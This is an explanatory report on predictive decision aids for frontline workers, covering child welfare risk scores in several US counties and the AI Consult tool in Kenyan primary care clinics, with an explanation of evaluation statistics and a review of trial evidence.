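# Predictive algorithms for frontline workers: when they improve decisions, when they erode skill, and how to evaluate them

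## What are these tools, and what do they tell a worker?

A predictive decision aid is software that compares a new case with records of past cases, estimates how likely an event is, and shows the result to a person who decides what to do. Child protection agencies use such software to sort reports of abuse, hospitals use it to spot patients who are becoming dangerously ill, and job centres use it to direct help to jobseekers. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of the US population lives in places where courts use a risk assessment tool for defendants awaiting trial. The output goes to frontline workers, who deal directly with clients, patients or callers and make or shape decisions about them.

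The political scientist Michael Lipsky (1969) described this kind of work in *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy*, long before most of the software existed. He defined a street-level bureaucrat as a public employee who constantly deals with citizens, has considerable independence on the job and can greatly affect those citizens' lives, such as a police officer, teacher or lower-court judge. All of these workers run short of time and facts. For example, an officer who breaks up a bar fight may be unable to find out who started it, and so arrests both parties. The public also expects these workers to treat everyone alike while also judging each case on its merits.

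Even with written rules, frontline workers have discretion, the freedom to choose among several permitted actions. Welfare regulations can be so long and change so often that staff can apply them only selectively, and no manual covers every quarrel a police officer has to handle. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, argued that workers cope with large caseloads through rationing and routine, and that these habits can together divert a policy from its intended direction. A decision aid gives workers a quick summary of records they have no time to read. It cannot supply facts that nobody recorded or determine what the agency should do about a given level of risk.

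### One report in Douglas County

In February 2019, child protection staff in Douglas County, a prosperous outer suburb of Denver, Colorado, began to use the Douglas County Decision Aide, a tool from the Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019), written by the developers, describes in unusual detail how the tool works.

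Suppose a teacher calls the county to say that an eight-year-old has come to school hungry, with a bruise on one arm. Staff call this a referral, and they must either investigate it ("screen in") or take no further action ("screen out"). Before the county had the tool, staff screened out 30% to 40% of referrals. The tool's score cannot help with emergencies, because the state's computer system matches new referrals with existing files only overnight.

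By Tuesday the software has linked the people named in the referral to state child welfare and public benefits records. Even this step can introduce errors. Under the county's original matching rule, a missing date of birth was enough to prevent a match, so the calculation could leave out a parent's long history without anyone noticing.

The software fills in 460 predictors from the linked records. A predictor is one coded item of information, such as the number of allegations in the past six months. The largest group, 218, concerns public benefits. Another 155 cover earlier contact with child welfare or juvenile justice, 51 cover age and gender, and 10 cover active cases. Only 26 describe the current referral, and they record who appears on it and in what role. None of the 460 represents the bruise. The developers started with 501 predictors and removed the 41 that related to race.

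A regression, which is a formula fitted to past cases, turns the predictors into a probability. The developers had 221,519 records from the Denver area and Larimer County, each standing for one child on one referral in 2015 or 2016. They fitted the model to about 70% of these and kept the rest for testing. The model is a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₆₀x₄₆₀))

Here p is the predicted chance that the child will leave home for foster care or another placement within 24 months, each x is a predictor, and each b is that predictor's weight. With 460 weights to set, a model can easily fit chance patterns in the old data that will not recur. The developers guarded against this with the lasso, a form of regularised regression. It finds the weights that predict best while keeping the sum of their absolute sizes below a fixed limit, which forces some weights to exactly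 zero and so removes those predictors. XGBoost, which adds together many decision trees, ranked the test cases better, but the developers chose the lasso because it was easier to run and interpret.

The last step converts p into a score. The developers sorted the predicted probabilities for the greater Denver region into 20 groups of equal size, so that the lowest 5% received a 1 and the highest 5% a 20. Every child on a referral gets a score, and the highest becomes the referral's score. Families in Douglas County have lower risk on average than families across the region, so low scores are more common there.

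On Tuesday morning, at least two caseworkers and a supervisor read the teacher's report and the family's history, discuss them and reach a decision. They open the score only after that. It appears on a dial beside a chart of the placement rate at each point of the scale. The county tried both orders and chose this one partly out of concern that a team that saw a high score first would screen the child in without further thought. Whatever the score, the team can keep its decision or change it. If the case goes forward, the investigator does not see the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, transcribed 41 of these meetings and found that a referral took about 12 minutes on average and that the score seldom changed the outcome.

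### Reading the score

When Eiermann and colleagues collected their data, children with a score of 20, the highest possible, had a 35% chance of placement outside the home within 24 months, compared with less than 5% for children with scores below 9. A score of 20 therefore does not mean a 20% risk, and the score does not establish that anyone has abused the child. The risk at the highest score is at least seven times that at the low scores, which is a good reason to look harder at the case. But a worker who assumed that every child with a score of 20 would be removed would be wrong about two times in three.

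To judge the tool as a whole, an evaluator has to count how its predictions turned out. The counts below are invented but consistent with the published rates.

| Score | Entered placement within 24 months | Did not enter placement | All children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| 17 to 19 | 61 | 239 | 300 |
| 1 to 16 | 64 | 1,536 | 1,600 |
| Total | 160 | 1,840 | 2,000 |

A threshold is the score at or above which an agency treats a case as high risk. If the agency in this example sets the threshold at 20, three measures follow:

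- Sensitivity, the share of children who entered placement that the tool had flagged, is 35 out of 160, or 22%.
- Specificity, the share of children who did not enter placement that the tool had left unflagged, is 1,775 out of 1,840, or 96%.
- Positive predictive value, the share of flagged children who went on to enter placement, is 35 out of 100, or 35%.

If the agency keeps the same model but lowers the threshold to 17, sensitivity rises to 60% (96 of 160), specificity falls to 83%, and positive predictive value falls to 24%. The agency flags 61 more of the children who will enter placement, but it also flags 304 who will not, up from 65.

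The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should be chosen for medical reasons, not by searching for the value that maximises some statistic. In their example, doctors who operate extensively on ovarian tumours whenever the chance of cancer reaches 10% accept up to nine such operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour. A child protection agency makes a similar trade-off between investigating families needlessly and missing children at risk, even if nobody has written it down.

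The high specificity in the example can be misleading. Most children never enter placement, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms. If only 80 of the 2,000 children entered placement, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same at a threshold of 20, the positive predictive value would drop from 35% to about 21%. An agency should expect a similar drop if it buys a tool that was tested on a higher-risk population than its own.

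Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the event then occurs. If the model assigns a 35% risk to 100 children and about 35 of them enter placement, it is well calibrated at that level. A model can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who experienced the event had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every predicted probability by 100 would make the predictions absurdly low but leave the AUROC unchanged. If a vendor quotes only the AUROC, the buyer cannot tell whether the model is well calibrated.

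### Placement as a substitute for harm

All of these measures show how well the model predicts placement, but the team on Tuesday morning wants to know whether the child is in danger. No database records danger directly, so the developers trained the model on a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for danger.

Placement depends partly on the child's situation and partly on what officials decided. It leaves out harm that nobody reported, and harm that ended because a relative stepped in or a parent accepted treatment. If staff in earlier years removed children more readily from some families than from others in equal danger, a model fitted to their decisions will reproduce the difference. The developers also defined the event as placement "if screened in", so the score forecasts what happens to a child whose case the county investigates, but does not estimate whether the investigation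 would help the child. Liu and colleagues regard this gap between predicting an outcome and improving it as a main reason accurate models sometimes fail to help people.

Whether a child is reported again is a worse proxy than removal, which at least requires a judge's order in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's Department of Human Services, which has used a similar tool since 2016, at first predicted both outcomes. It later stopped predicting repeat reports, explaining in a 2024 research summary that a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

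The Douglas County developers were open about the problem and checked their score against severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents recorded more than 60 days after a referral. About 27% of these cases had earlier scored 19 or 20, the top tenth of the scale, and only 5.8% had scored in the bottom quarter, so the score does carry information about serious harm. But nearly three-quarters of the cases had never scored 19 or 20, even though the developers used the highest score for any child with several earlier referrals. This method somewhat overstates the score's performance, because a child with many referrals has more chances to reach 19.

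The same check shows that a model can be fair by one standard and doubtful by another. Black children and other children with the same score entered placement at the same rate, so the scores were well calibrated across groups for that outcome. Children who had scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as the rest to have a fatal or near-fatal incident, but among Black children the ratio was only 1.4. The numbers were small and the difference between groups was not statistically significant, but Vaithianathan and colleagues still advised telling staff about it. Such evidence is scarce. *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (2024) found few quantitative studies of whether such models measure "risk" validly.

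The choice of proxy also affects any judgement of the workers. In past referrals, the developers found that staff had screened in 46% of the children with a score of 1, of whom 0.3% entered placement within two years. Staff had screened out more than 40% of those with a score of 20, and 27% of these children were later referred again and entered placement. The result for children who scored 20 is hard to explain except as poor judgement. The result for those who scored 1 is weaker evidence, because staff may have had good reason to visit a child with no history and a fresh injury, and the visit may have been worthwhile even if the child was not removed.

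### Recommendations, alerts and written comments

The Douglas County tool produces a ranking score, which the worker then has to turn into a yes-or-no decision. Other decision aids do more to turn a score into a decision.

A recommendation names a course of action. In Allegheny County, when a referral scores 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the call screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects screening in. It preselects screening out when the score is 12 or below and every child is seven or older. Supervisors can override the default, and the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that they regularly do. The model resembles the one in Douglas County, but Allegheny's agency has chosen the thresholds in advance, and disagreeing with the recommendation takes an extra step.

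An interrupting alert appears unprompted when a predicted risk crosses a threshold. Hospitals use such alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which early treatment matters. In an outside test cited by Liu and colleagues, the widely used Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while producing alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients. Each alert takes attention, and staff who get that many may stop reading them. The absence of an alert can also mislead a nurse who takes it as a sign that the patient is well.

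A language model, software trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can comment on what a worker has written. For example, a clinician who types up a consultation might get the comment that the notes mention a fever but no malaria test. Unlike the Douglas County score, these comments can draw on details of the present case, including the bruise, if the worker wrote them down. They are also harder to measure, because they usually come with no probability to calibrate and a single comment may contain both a useful reminder and a false statement. Qualified people have to read the comments and decide which were right before an evaluator can fill in a table like the one above.

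## Do child protection teams decide better when they can see a risk score?

The evidence suggests, though not firmly, that teams decide better when they can see a score. Researchers have run three trials that randomised whether staff could see one. In Larimer County, Colorado, children whose cases came up when staff could see the score went on to have fewer hospital visits of the kinds linked to abuse and neglect. In Northampton County, supervisors who could see the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care, and fewer new reports of maltreatment followed. In Douglas County, the score made little measurable difference. Allegheny County has had no such trial, but researchers have compared its decisions before and after it adopted its tool in 2016.

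A better decision here is one that leaves children safer without intruding on families more than the added safety justifies. Agreement with the score doesn't show that a team decided well, because the score itself may be poor.

### Larimer County: the same number of investigations, fewer injuries

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) provides the most detailed results. It followed 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals between November 2020 and March 2022. The paper describes the site only as one of Colorado's largest counties, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies it as Larimer in its 2024 research summary. The tool closely resembled the one in Douglas County and drew mostly on the household's earlier contact with child protection.

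Three or four teams of about five workers met each weekday morning and looked up every referral in the software, which showed scores only for randomly chosen households. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again, which mattered because the average child was the subject of 2.2 referrals during the trial. Workers did not have to consult the tool, but their notes included a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available. Grimon and Mills compared all the children assigned to the tool with all those assigned to go without it, whether or not the team looked, because comparing only the cases where a team chose to look would have undone the randomisation.

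To measure harm, the researchers linked the children to statewide hospital and emergency records that were unavailable to both the workers and the model. They started counting 30 days after the referral because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit. The intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors. Each shows the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes zero, chance could plausibly explain the result.

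| Type of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children without the score | Change with the score | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 54.3 | −13% | −28% to +3% |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | −43% to +2% |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | −36% to +13% |
| Substance exposure or abuse | 7.9 | −44% | −88% to +2% |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | −82% to +12% |
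| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | −16% | −71% to +40% |

The 21% fall in injury admissions, the trial's best-known result, therefore amounts to between three and four fewer admissions per 100 children, and the data are consistent with anything from a very large benefit to none. But all six measures favoured the tool group. When the researchers averaged them into a single harm index, children in the tool group scored 0.05 standard deviations lower, with an interval for the reduction from just above zero to about 0.10 and a p-value of 0.046. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant, so this result only just qualifies. Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance but not the method of combining them. A plain count of hospital visits in these categories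 gave a 13% fall with a p-value of 0.10.

The tool seems to have helped most with the worst cases. The share of children in the top 1% of the harm index fell from 1.5% to about 0.6%, or roughly 20 fewer children. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it deserves less weight than its p-value of 0.004 suggests. They also used it to estimate that the tool saved more than the roughly $280,000 it cost over two years. That estimate counts those children as prevented cases of maltreatment, although many of them may already have been maltreated before the trial.

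Some of the checks are reassuring. For 11% of the children assigned to the tool, workers tried to see a score but the software could not show one, and those children fared about the same as the group not assigned to the tool. The total number of hospital visits did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that families had stopped seeking care.

The estimates have changed between versions of the paper, though. In a 2024 abstract for the American Economic Association conference session *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services*, the same researchers put the fall in injuries at 32% and reported that workers with the tool investigated more low-scoring children and fewer high-scoring ones. They have since excluded 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool, and the odd shift away from high-scoring children disappeared.

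Teams investigated about 30% of referrals with or without the score, and seeing it did not significantly change how often they investigated high-scoring children. If the tool helped, it must have changed which children teams investigated, and two comparisons suggest that it did. Children screened out when teams had the score later scored 0.06 standard deviations lower on the harm index than children screened out without it. Nobody had investigated either group on that referral, so the difference points to better choices about whom not to investigate, although it falls just short of significance. Among children screened in, investigators found an injury in about 11% of cases when teams had the score and 6% when they did not. The investigators recorded these injuries themselves and normally did not know the score.

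A county can investigate the same share of high-scoring children as before and still make better choices about which ones. Suppose 100 children have high scores, 20 of them are in danger now, and the county can investigate only 30 of the 100, whether or not its team sees the scores. Without the scores, those 30 investigations reach eight of the children in danger. With them, the team puts less effort into piecing together old records and more into the present complaint, and the 30 investigations reach twelve.

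Grimon and Mills favour an explanation of this kind. When teams could see the score, their meeting notes more often mentioned custody or the family's other children, and more often used words such as "new" and "prior" that set the complaint against the family's past. Harm fell mostly in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. But the changes in wording were small, about 7% in each case, and the trial cannot separate the value of the number from the value of a prompt to think about family history.

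### Northampton County: more placements and fewer new reports

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated a score in Northampton County with 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received the score alongside the usual case records. When supervisors had the score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care and to get services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

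Many people would have expected this pattern in Larimer County, but it did not appear there. Both results can be right because the staff were making different decisions. A Larimer team was choosing whom to visit, and a score built from past records is of little help in judging whether today's complaint justifies a visit. Colorado law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the family's history, and forbids one when the allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect. The agency also already knew many of the high-scoring children. Within the previous year, it had investigated 30% of those with the top score. In Northampton County, the decisions that changed were about services and placement, for which a long history of trouble may be a better guide to how much a family needs.

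Another, more general reason is that a visit may not help a high-risk child much. Suppose one child has a 40% risk, but the family already sees a caseworker every week, so another investigation would lower the risk only to 39%. A second child has a 15% risk that a first visit would cut to 5%. The visit would prevent ten times as much harm in the second family, although the first child has the higher score. If the highest-risk children were getting too little help in Northampton County but not in Larimer County, giving high scorers more help would work in Northampton and be wasted in Larimer.

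The two trials do not confirm each other, however, because they measured benefit differently. Baron and colleagues found fewer later reports. In Larimer County, hospital visits fell, but later reports fell by only 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Grimon and Mills conclude that such reports are a noisy measure of children's welfare, since they depend on who is watching the family and how readily that person calls. In their trial, reports from the police, which investigators tend to confirm, fell by 12.5%, while reports from less reliable sources such as schools rose by 7.6%, though neither change was statistically significant.

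### Is more placement a benefit?

A rise in foster placements is not a benefit by itself. Placement helps a child who would otherwise have suffered serious harm, but a child who would have been safe at home with some support needlessly loses daily life with parents and perhaps siblings. Evaluators have to follow the children afterwards to tell these cases apart. Checking whether placements match the scores does not help, because some models, including those in Colorado and Allegheny County, predict placement itself. Placing more high-scoring children will make such a model look more accurate even if every additional removal was a mistake.

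Baron and colleagues did track later reports, and a decline is what better decisions should produce. But foster care can reduce reports even if the decisions are no better, because while a child is in care, nobody can observe what the parents would have done at home. Jason Baron and other co-authors made the same point in a 2024 American Economic Association abstract, where they had to correct for this problem when measuring investigators' skill.

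Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each arm of a trial has 1,000 high-risk children, and 30% of those who stay at home are the subject of a new report within a year. Without the score, supervisors place 100 children outside the home, and 270 of the other 900 are reported again. With the score, they place 150, and 255 of the other 850 are reported again. New reports are almost 6% lower with the score because fewer children stay at home, even though the homes are no safer.

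In the example, the score led to 50 more placements, so the mechanical effect can account for at most 50 fewer children with a new report. If the number had fallen by 80, something else, perhaps the extra services, would have to explain at least 30. Comparing only the children who stayed at home would be a worse way to test for other effects. Supervisors with the score would have removed more of the riskiest children, which alone would make the remaining children look safer. Outcomes that are visible wherever a child lives, such as injuries treated in hospital, avoid most of the mechanical effect.

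Services can also have the opposite mechanical effect and increase reports, because they bring more professionals into a home, and in the United States many of them must by law report suspected abuse. A family that gets help may be reported more often even as its children become safer. The Northampton result is good evidence that a score can change what supervisors do for the children it ranks highest, but weaker evidence that those children are better off.

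### Douglas County: too little data to tell

Douglas County introduced its Decision Aide as a year-long trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid* page. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran the trial and examined whether the score changed screening decisions, later reports, foster placements and the time staff needed.

The effects were small. Eiermann and colleagues, a group that includes all three researchers, report that teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk cases and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones, possibly because the teams feared missing a child in danger. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites a reduction of about 5% in time per referral, which is a little over half a minute of the average 12-minute discussion.

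The trial could not determine whether the tool made children safer. Grimon and Mills attribute this to disruption from COVID and to the way the trial assigned the tool. Teams were randomly assigned the tool on particular days, so a family reported more than once was randomized each time. If half the meetings had the tool, a family with two referrals would have a 75% chance of at least one discussion with the score, and a family with three referrals would have an 88% chance. Over time, teams would have seen the score for most of the frequently reported families at least once. The two groups would become hard to tell apart, and the measured difference between them would understate any benefit to children.

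Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The Douglas County trial had low power, so its null result is only weak evidence of no effect and does not contradict the other two. Even the larger Larimer trial had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change in removals, so removals may have changed even though the trial did not detect it.

### Allegheny County before and after 2016

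Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, gave its tool to all call screeners at once, so evaluators have had to compare decisions before and after. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, studied about 31,000 children referred before the county introduced the tool and 34,000 referred after. They looked only at referrals where staff could choose whether to investigate, mostly allegations of neglect, because Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report of abuse as the state defines it. They mainly used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier monthly trend forward and tests whether the level or slope changed when the tool was introduced.

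The evaluators counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the investigator took further action or if someone reported the child again within 60 days. By this measure, accuracy rose once the tool was in use, though part of the gain faded over time. Investigators in Allegheny County do not see the score, so it cannot have pushed them directly towards further action. Decisions to screen out became slightly less accurate, if they changed at all. The share of children whom staff screened in had been falling but largely stopped falling once the tool was in use. Consistency was one of the county's aims, but it did not improve significantly among the 11 screeners with enough cases to compare.

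The design's weakness is that other things changed when the tool came in. The county had required a home visit before screening out any family with a child under seven, and it lowered that age to four. Monthly volume also rose, from about 1,600 children to about 1,900. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services accepted in its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) that such methods are less robust than a randomised trial.

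In a 2023 follow-up, which the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises, the same evaluators found that the county was opening 20% fewer cases among discretionary referrals. Case openings fell by a similar proportion among mandatory referrals, where the score played no part in the decision, so the tool may not have caused the drop. Other researchers, using a different method, found that the share of investigations leading to an open case had risen, and the tool's effect on case openings remains unknown.

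### The racial gap

Over half of the discretionary and mandatory referrals in Allegheny County involve a Black child, though only 13.5% of the county's residents are Black. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) used referrals from 2010 to 2020 to test whether the county's risk-scoring tool widened or narrowed racial differences in treatment. Before the tool was introduced, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child. Real differences in danger could explain part of this gap, but the researchers estimate that it was still between 8.8 and 10.5 points among children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

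After the tool arrived, the overall gap shrank by 3.3 points, leaving most of it in place. The gap in removals from home within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or 48%. For removals the researchers could also use the mandatory referrals as a comparison group:

effect on the gap = (change in the gap among discretionary referrals) − (change in the gap among mandatory referrals)

This subtraction removes any trend in how Black and white families were treated across the whole system, and it gave a similar answer. It cannot remove a change that affected only discretionary referrals, such as the new rule on home visits, if that change affected Black and white families differently. Earlier versions of the study produced larger figures. The county's 2024 summary reports a 73% reduction in the removal gap, counting only referrals that staff had screened in. Two of the three authors also lead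 a research programme on such risk models, and Vaithianathan led the development of the Larimer tool.

The racial gap narrowed mostly among high-risk referrals, where the software preselects an investigation. This default leaves screeners less room to treat similar families differently. But people will disagree about whether a narrower gap is an improvement if more families of both races are investigated. For example, if staff go from investigating 70% of Black families and 60% of white families at a given score to investigating 80% and 78%, the gap falls from ten points to two. This may have happened at the highest scores, since the county reports that screening-in rose there and fell among the lowest scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that both groups gained, because staff made fewer errors in each direction for both Black and white children. But they define an error by whether a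 removal followed, so their test has the same problems as other uses of placement as a proxy for harm.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's 2019 evaluation is less encouraging. They found that the gain in accuracy faded faster for Black children, and that the tool did more to halt the decline in investigations for them than for white children. They used a different comparison, though, and their follow-up found a narrower gap. The 2026 paper is the better guide because it covers a longer period and has a comparison group for removals, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat its exact percentages as settled.

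The trials add little evidence on race. In Larimer County, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to screen in a Black child with a below-median score than a non-Black child with a similar score, and with the tool the difference almost vanished. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. In a group of 23, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and more after accounting for siblings. Point estimates also suggested that the tool at least halved differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but none of those reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result for the four groups, which Grimon and Mills later traced to a software error. In Northampton County, Baron and colleagues found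 no evidence that the score widened racial disparities, which is somewhat reassuring but weaker than evidence that disparities stayed the same.

### Surveillance of poor families

Besides the racial gap, critics object to the data these tools learn from, which come from public agencies that hold far more records on poor families. A parent who gets drug treatment through a public programme may leave an entry in the county's data, while one who pays a private clinic does not. In Douglas County, nearly half of the predictors concerned public benefits. Past contact with child protection also raises the score, so a family that a hostile neighbour or former partner has reported several times can score higher at the next referral. If the higher score leads to another investigation, that investigation is added to the family's record.

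Families have little chance to object. The Associated Press reported in a 2022 investigation of the Allegheny tool that parents and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores, so they can never be sure what part the algorithm played in their case. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes a study from the same year in which researchers held seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Most reactions were negative. Participants saw the tools as extending surveillance by an agency that punishes families more than it supports them, and some thought the money would do more good if given to families. The county replies that participants had not seen the evidence of narrower racial gaps, and that some of their complaints were about child protection in general.

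The strongest evidence against the critics comes from Larimer County, where access to the score did not increase the number of investigations and harm to children appears to have fallen. Children in families that received food stamps seem to have gained at least as much as others, although that comparison is imprecise. The same trial also partly supports the critics, since Grimon and Mills estimate that following the scores alone would have led to more investigations of low-income and Hispanic families, which the workers' judgement prevented. The evidence against the critics is weaker in Northampton County, where intervention in the lives of the highest-risk families increased, and in Allegheny County, where the software makes investigation the default for high scores.

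The trials were also too short, at fourteen and seventeen months, to rule out the feedback that critics fear, in which an investigation today raises the same family's score five years from now. And each trial compared an agency that had a score with the same agency without one, so it could not show whether a county should investigate fewer families altogether or spend the money on rent and childcare. Answering that would take a different experiment, with direct help to families as one of the arms.

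## Do decision aids improve results for patients?

Decision aids in medicine have improved clinicians' decisions more often than they have improved patients' health. One of the best-studied examples is AI Consult, a language model that checks the notes of clinical officers at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. In two large studies, officers with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, but neither study showed that their patients did better. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening had a more favourable result, probably in part because it reorganised the radiologists' work as well as advising them.

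### How AI Consult works

Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care. They train for three years and then intern for one. They treat patients of all ages for almost any complaint, often with no senior doctor to ask. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works during a visit. When an officer finishes one part of the electronic record, such as the history, diagnosis or prescription, and clicks elsewhere, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A coloured signal appears a few seconds later. Green means the model found no problem, and yellow offers advice the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a box the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can still leave the decision unchanged.

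In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. The AI tool displayed a yellow box advising her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She listened, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. The tool helped this child because it flagged something Njeri had missed, she acted on the advice, and the defect was treatable.

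### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the records

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between late January and mid-April 2025. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. For the other half, the software logged the alerts but did not show them. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

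After a month of getting used to the tool, officers who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 per 100 visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49. The panel evidently defined errors broadly, and most of them cannot have mattered much in the short run. Fewer than four in ten patients answered a follow-up call eight days later, but even without the tool, only 4.3% of those who answered said they were not feeling better. With the tool the figure was 3.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

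The tool had a much smaller effect in its first month, when treatment errors were only 4% lower and the data were consistent with no change. Officers using it left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as officers who could not see the alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues to coach the others, and showed each officer their rank on unresolved alerts. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to about 20%, while it stayed near 40% among officers who could not see them. Penda had also made the software faster and adjusted its prompts during the first month, so coaching may not explain the whole improvement.

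The physicians judged written records, which is a weakness because the tool prompts officers to write more. By the end, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without, and a well-documented visit can look like better care than it was. The raters also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since they did not know who had the tool, this disagreement would normally make a real difference harder to detect and be unlikely to create a false one. OpenAI funded the study, chose the raters and employed several of the researchers.

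### The 2026 trial: why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) made patients' health the main outcome in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, assigning 52 to the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer could not realistically switch between working with and without the tool.

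In the trial, a treatment failure meant that, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which officers had the tool.

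Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds ratio is the odds of failure with the tool divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 favours the tool. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08. Adjusting for clinic and officer lowers it to 0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.08. Because failure was rare, 0.77 means roughly 23% fewer failures with the tool, and the interval runs from 45% fewer to 8% more.

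The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups were distributed differently across the clinics. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At Pipeline, 90 saw an officer with the tool and 585 saw one without it. At Zimmerman, the largest site, the numbers were 1,088 with and 401 without. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where most patients saw an officer with the tool, the tool group will look worse in the totals even if the tool helps at every clinic. The invented figures below show how this happens.

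| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A (harder cases) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) | 36 of 1,200 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B (easier cases) | 12 of 1,200 (1.0%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 28 of 1,600 (1.75%) | 39 of 1,600 (2.4%) |

In each of these clinics the tool cuts failures by a quarter, but the combined failure rate is 39% higher with the tool. This is called Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis mostly avoids the problem by comparing patients within the same clinic. It also allows for differences between officers, so a few busy officers with unusual results carry less weight than in the raw totals.

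The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average across clinics. Michigan Public described the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the tool group had eight more failures than the other group. In absolute terms, the researchers estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

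The trial was also too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. The researchers planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is an ambitious target when officers are free to ignore the advice. Under their assumptions about clustering, a trial would need nearly 39,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 23% reduction.

### Better plans and half-followed alerts

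The family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with the tool had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. This result agrees with the 2025 study and has the same limitation, which is that the physicians judged what officers wrote.

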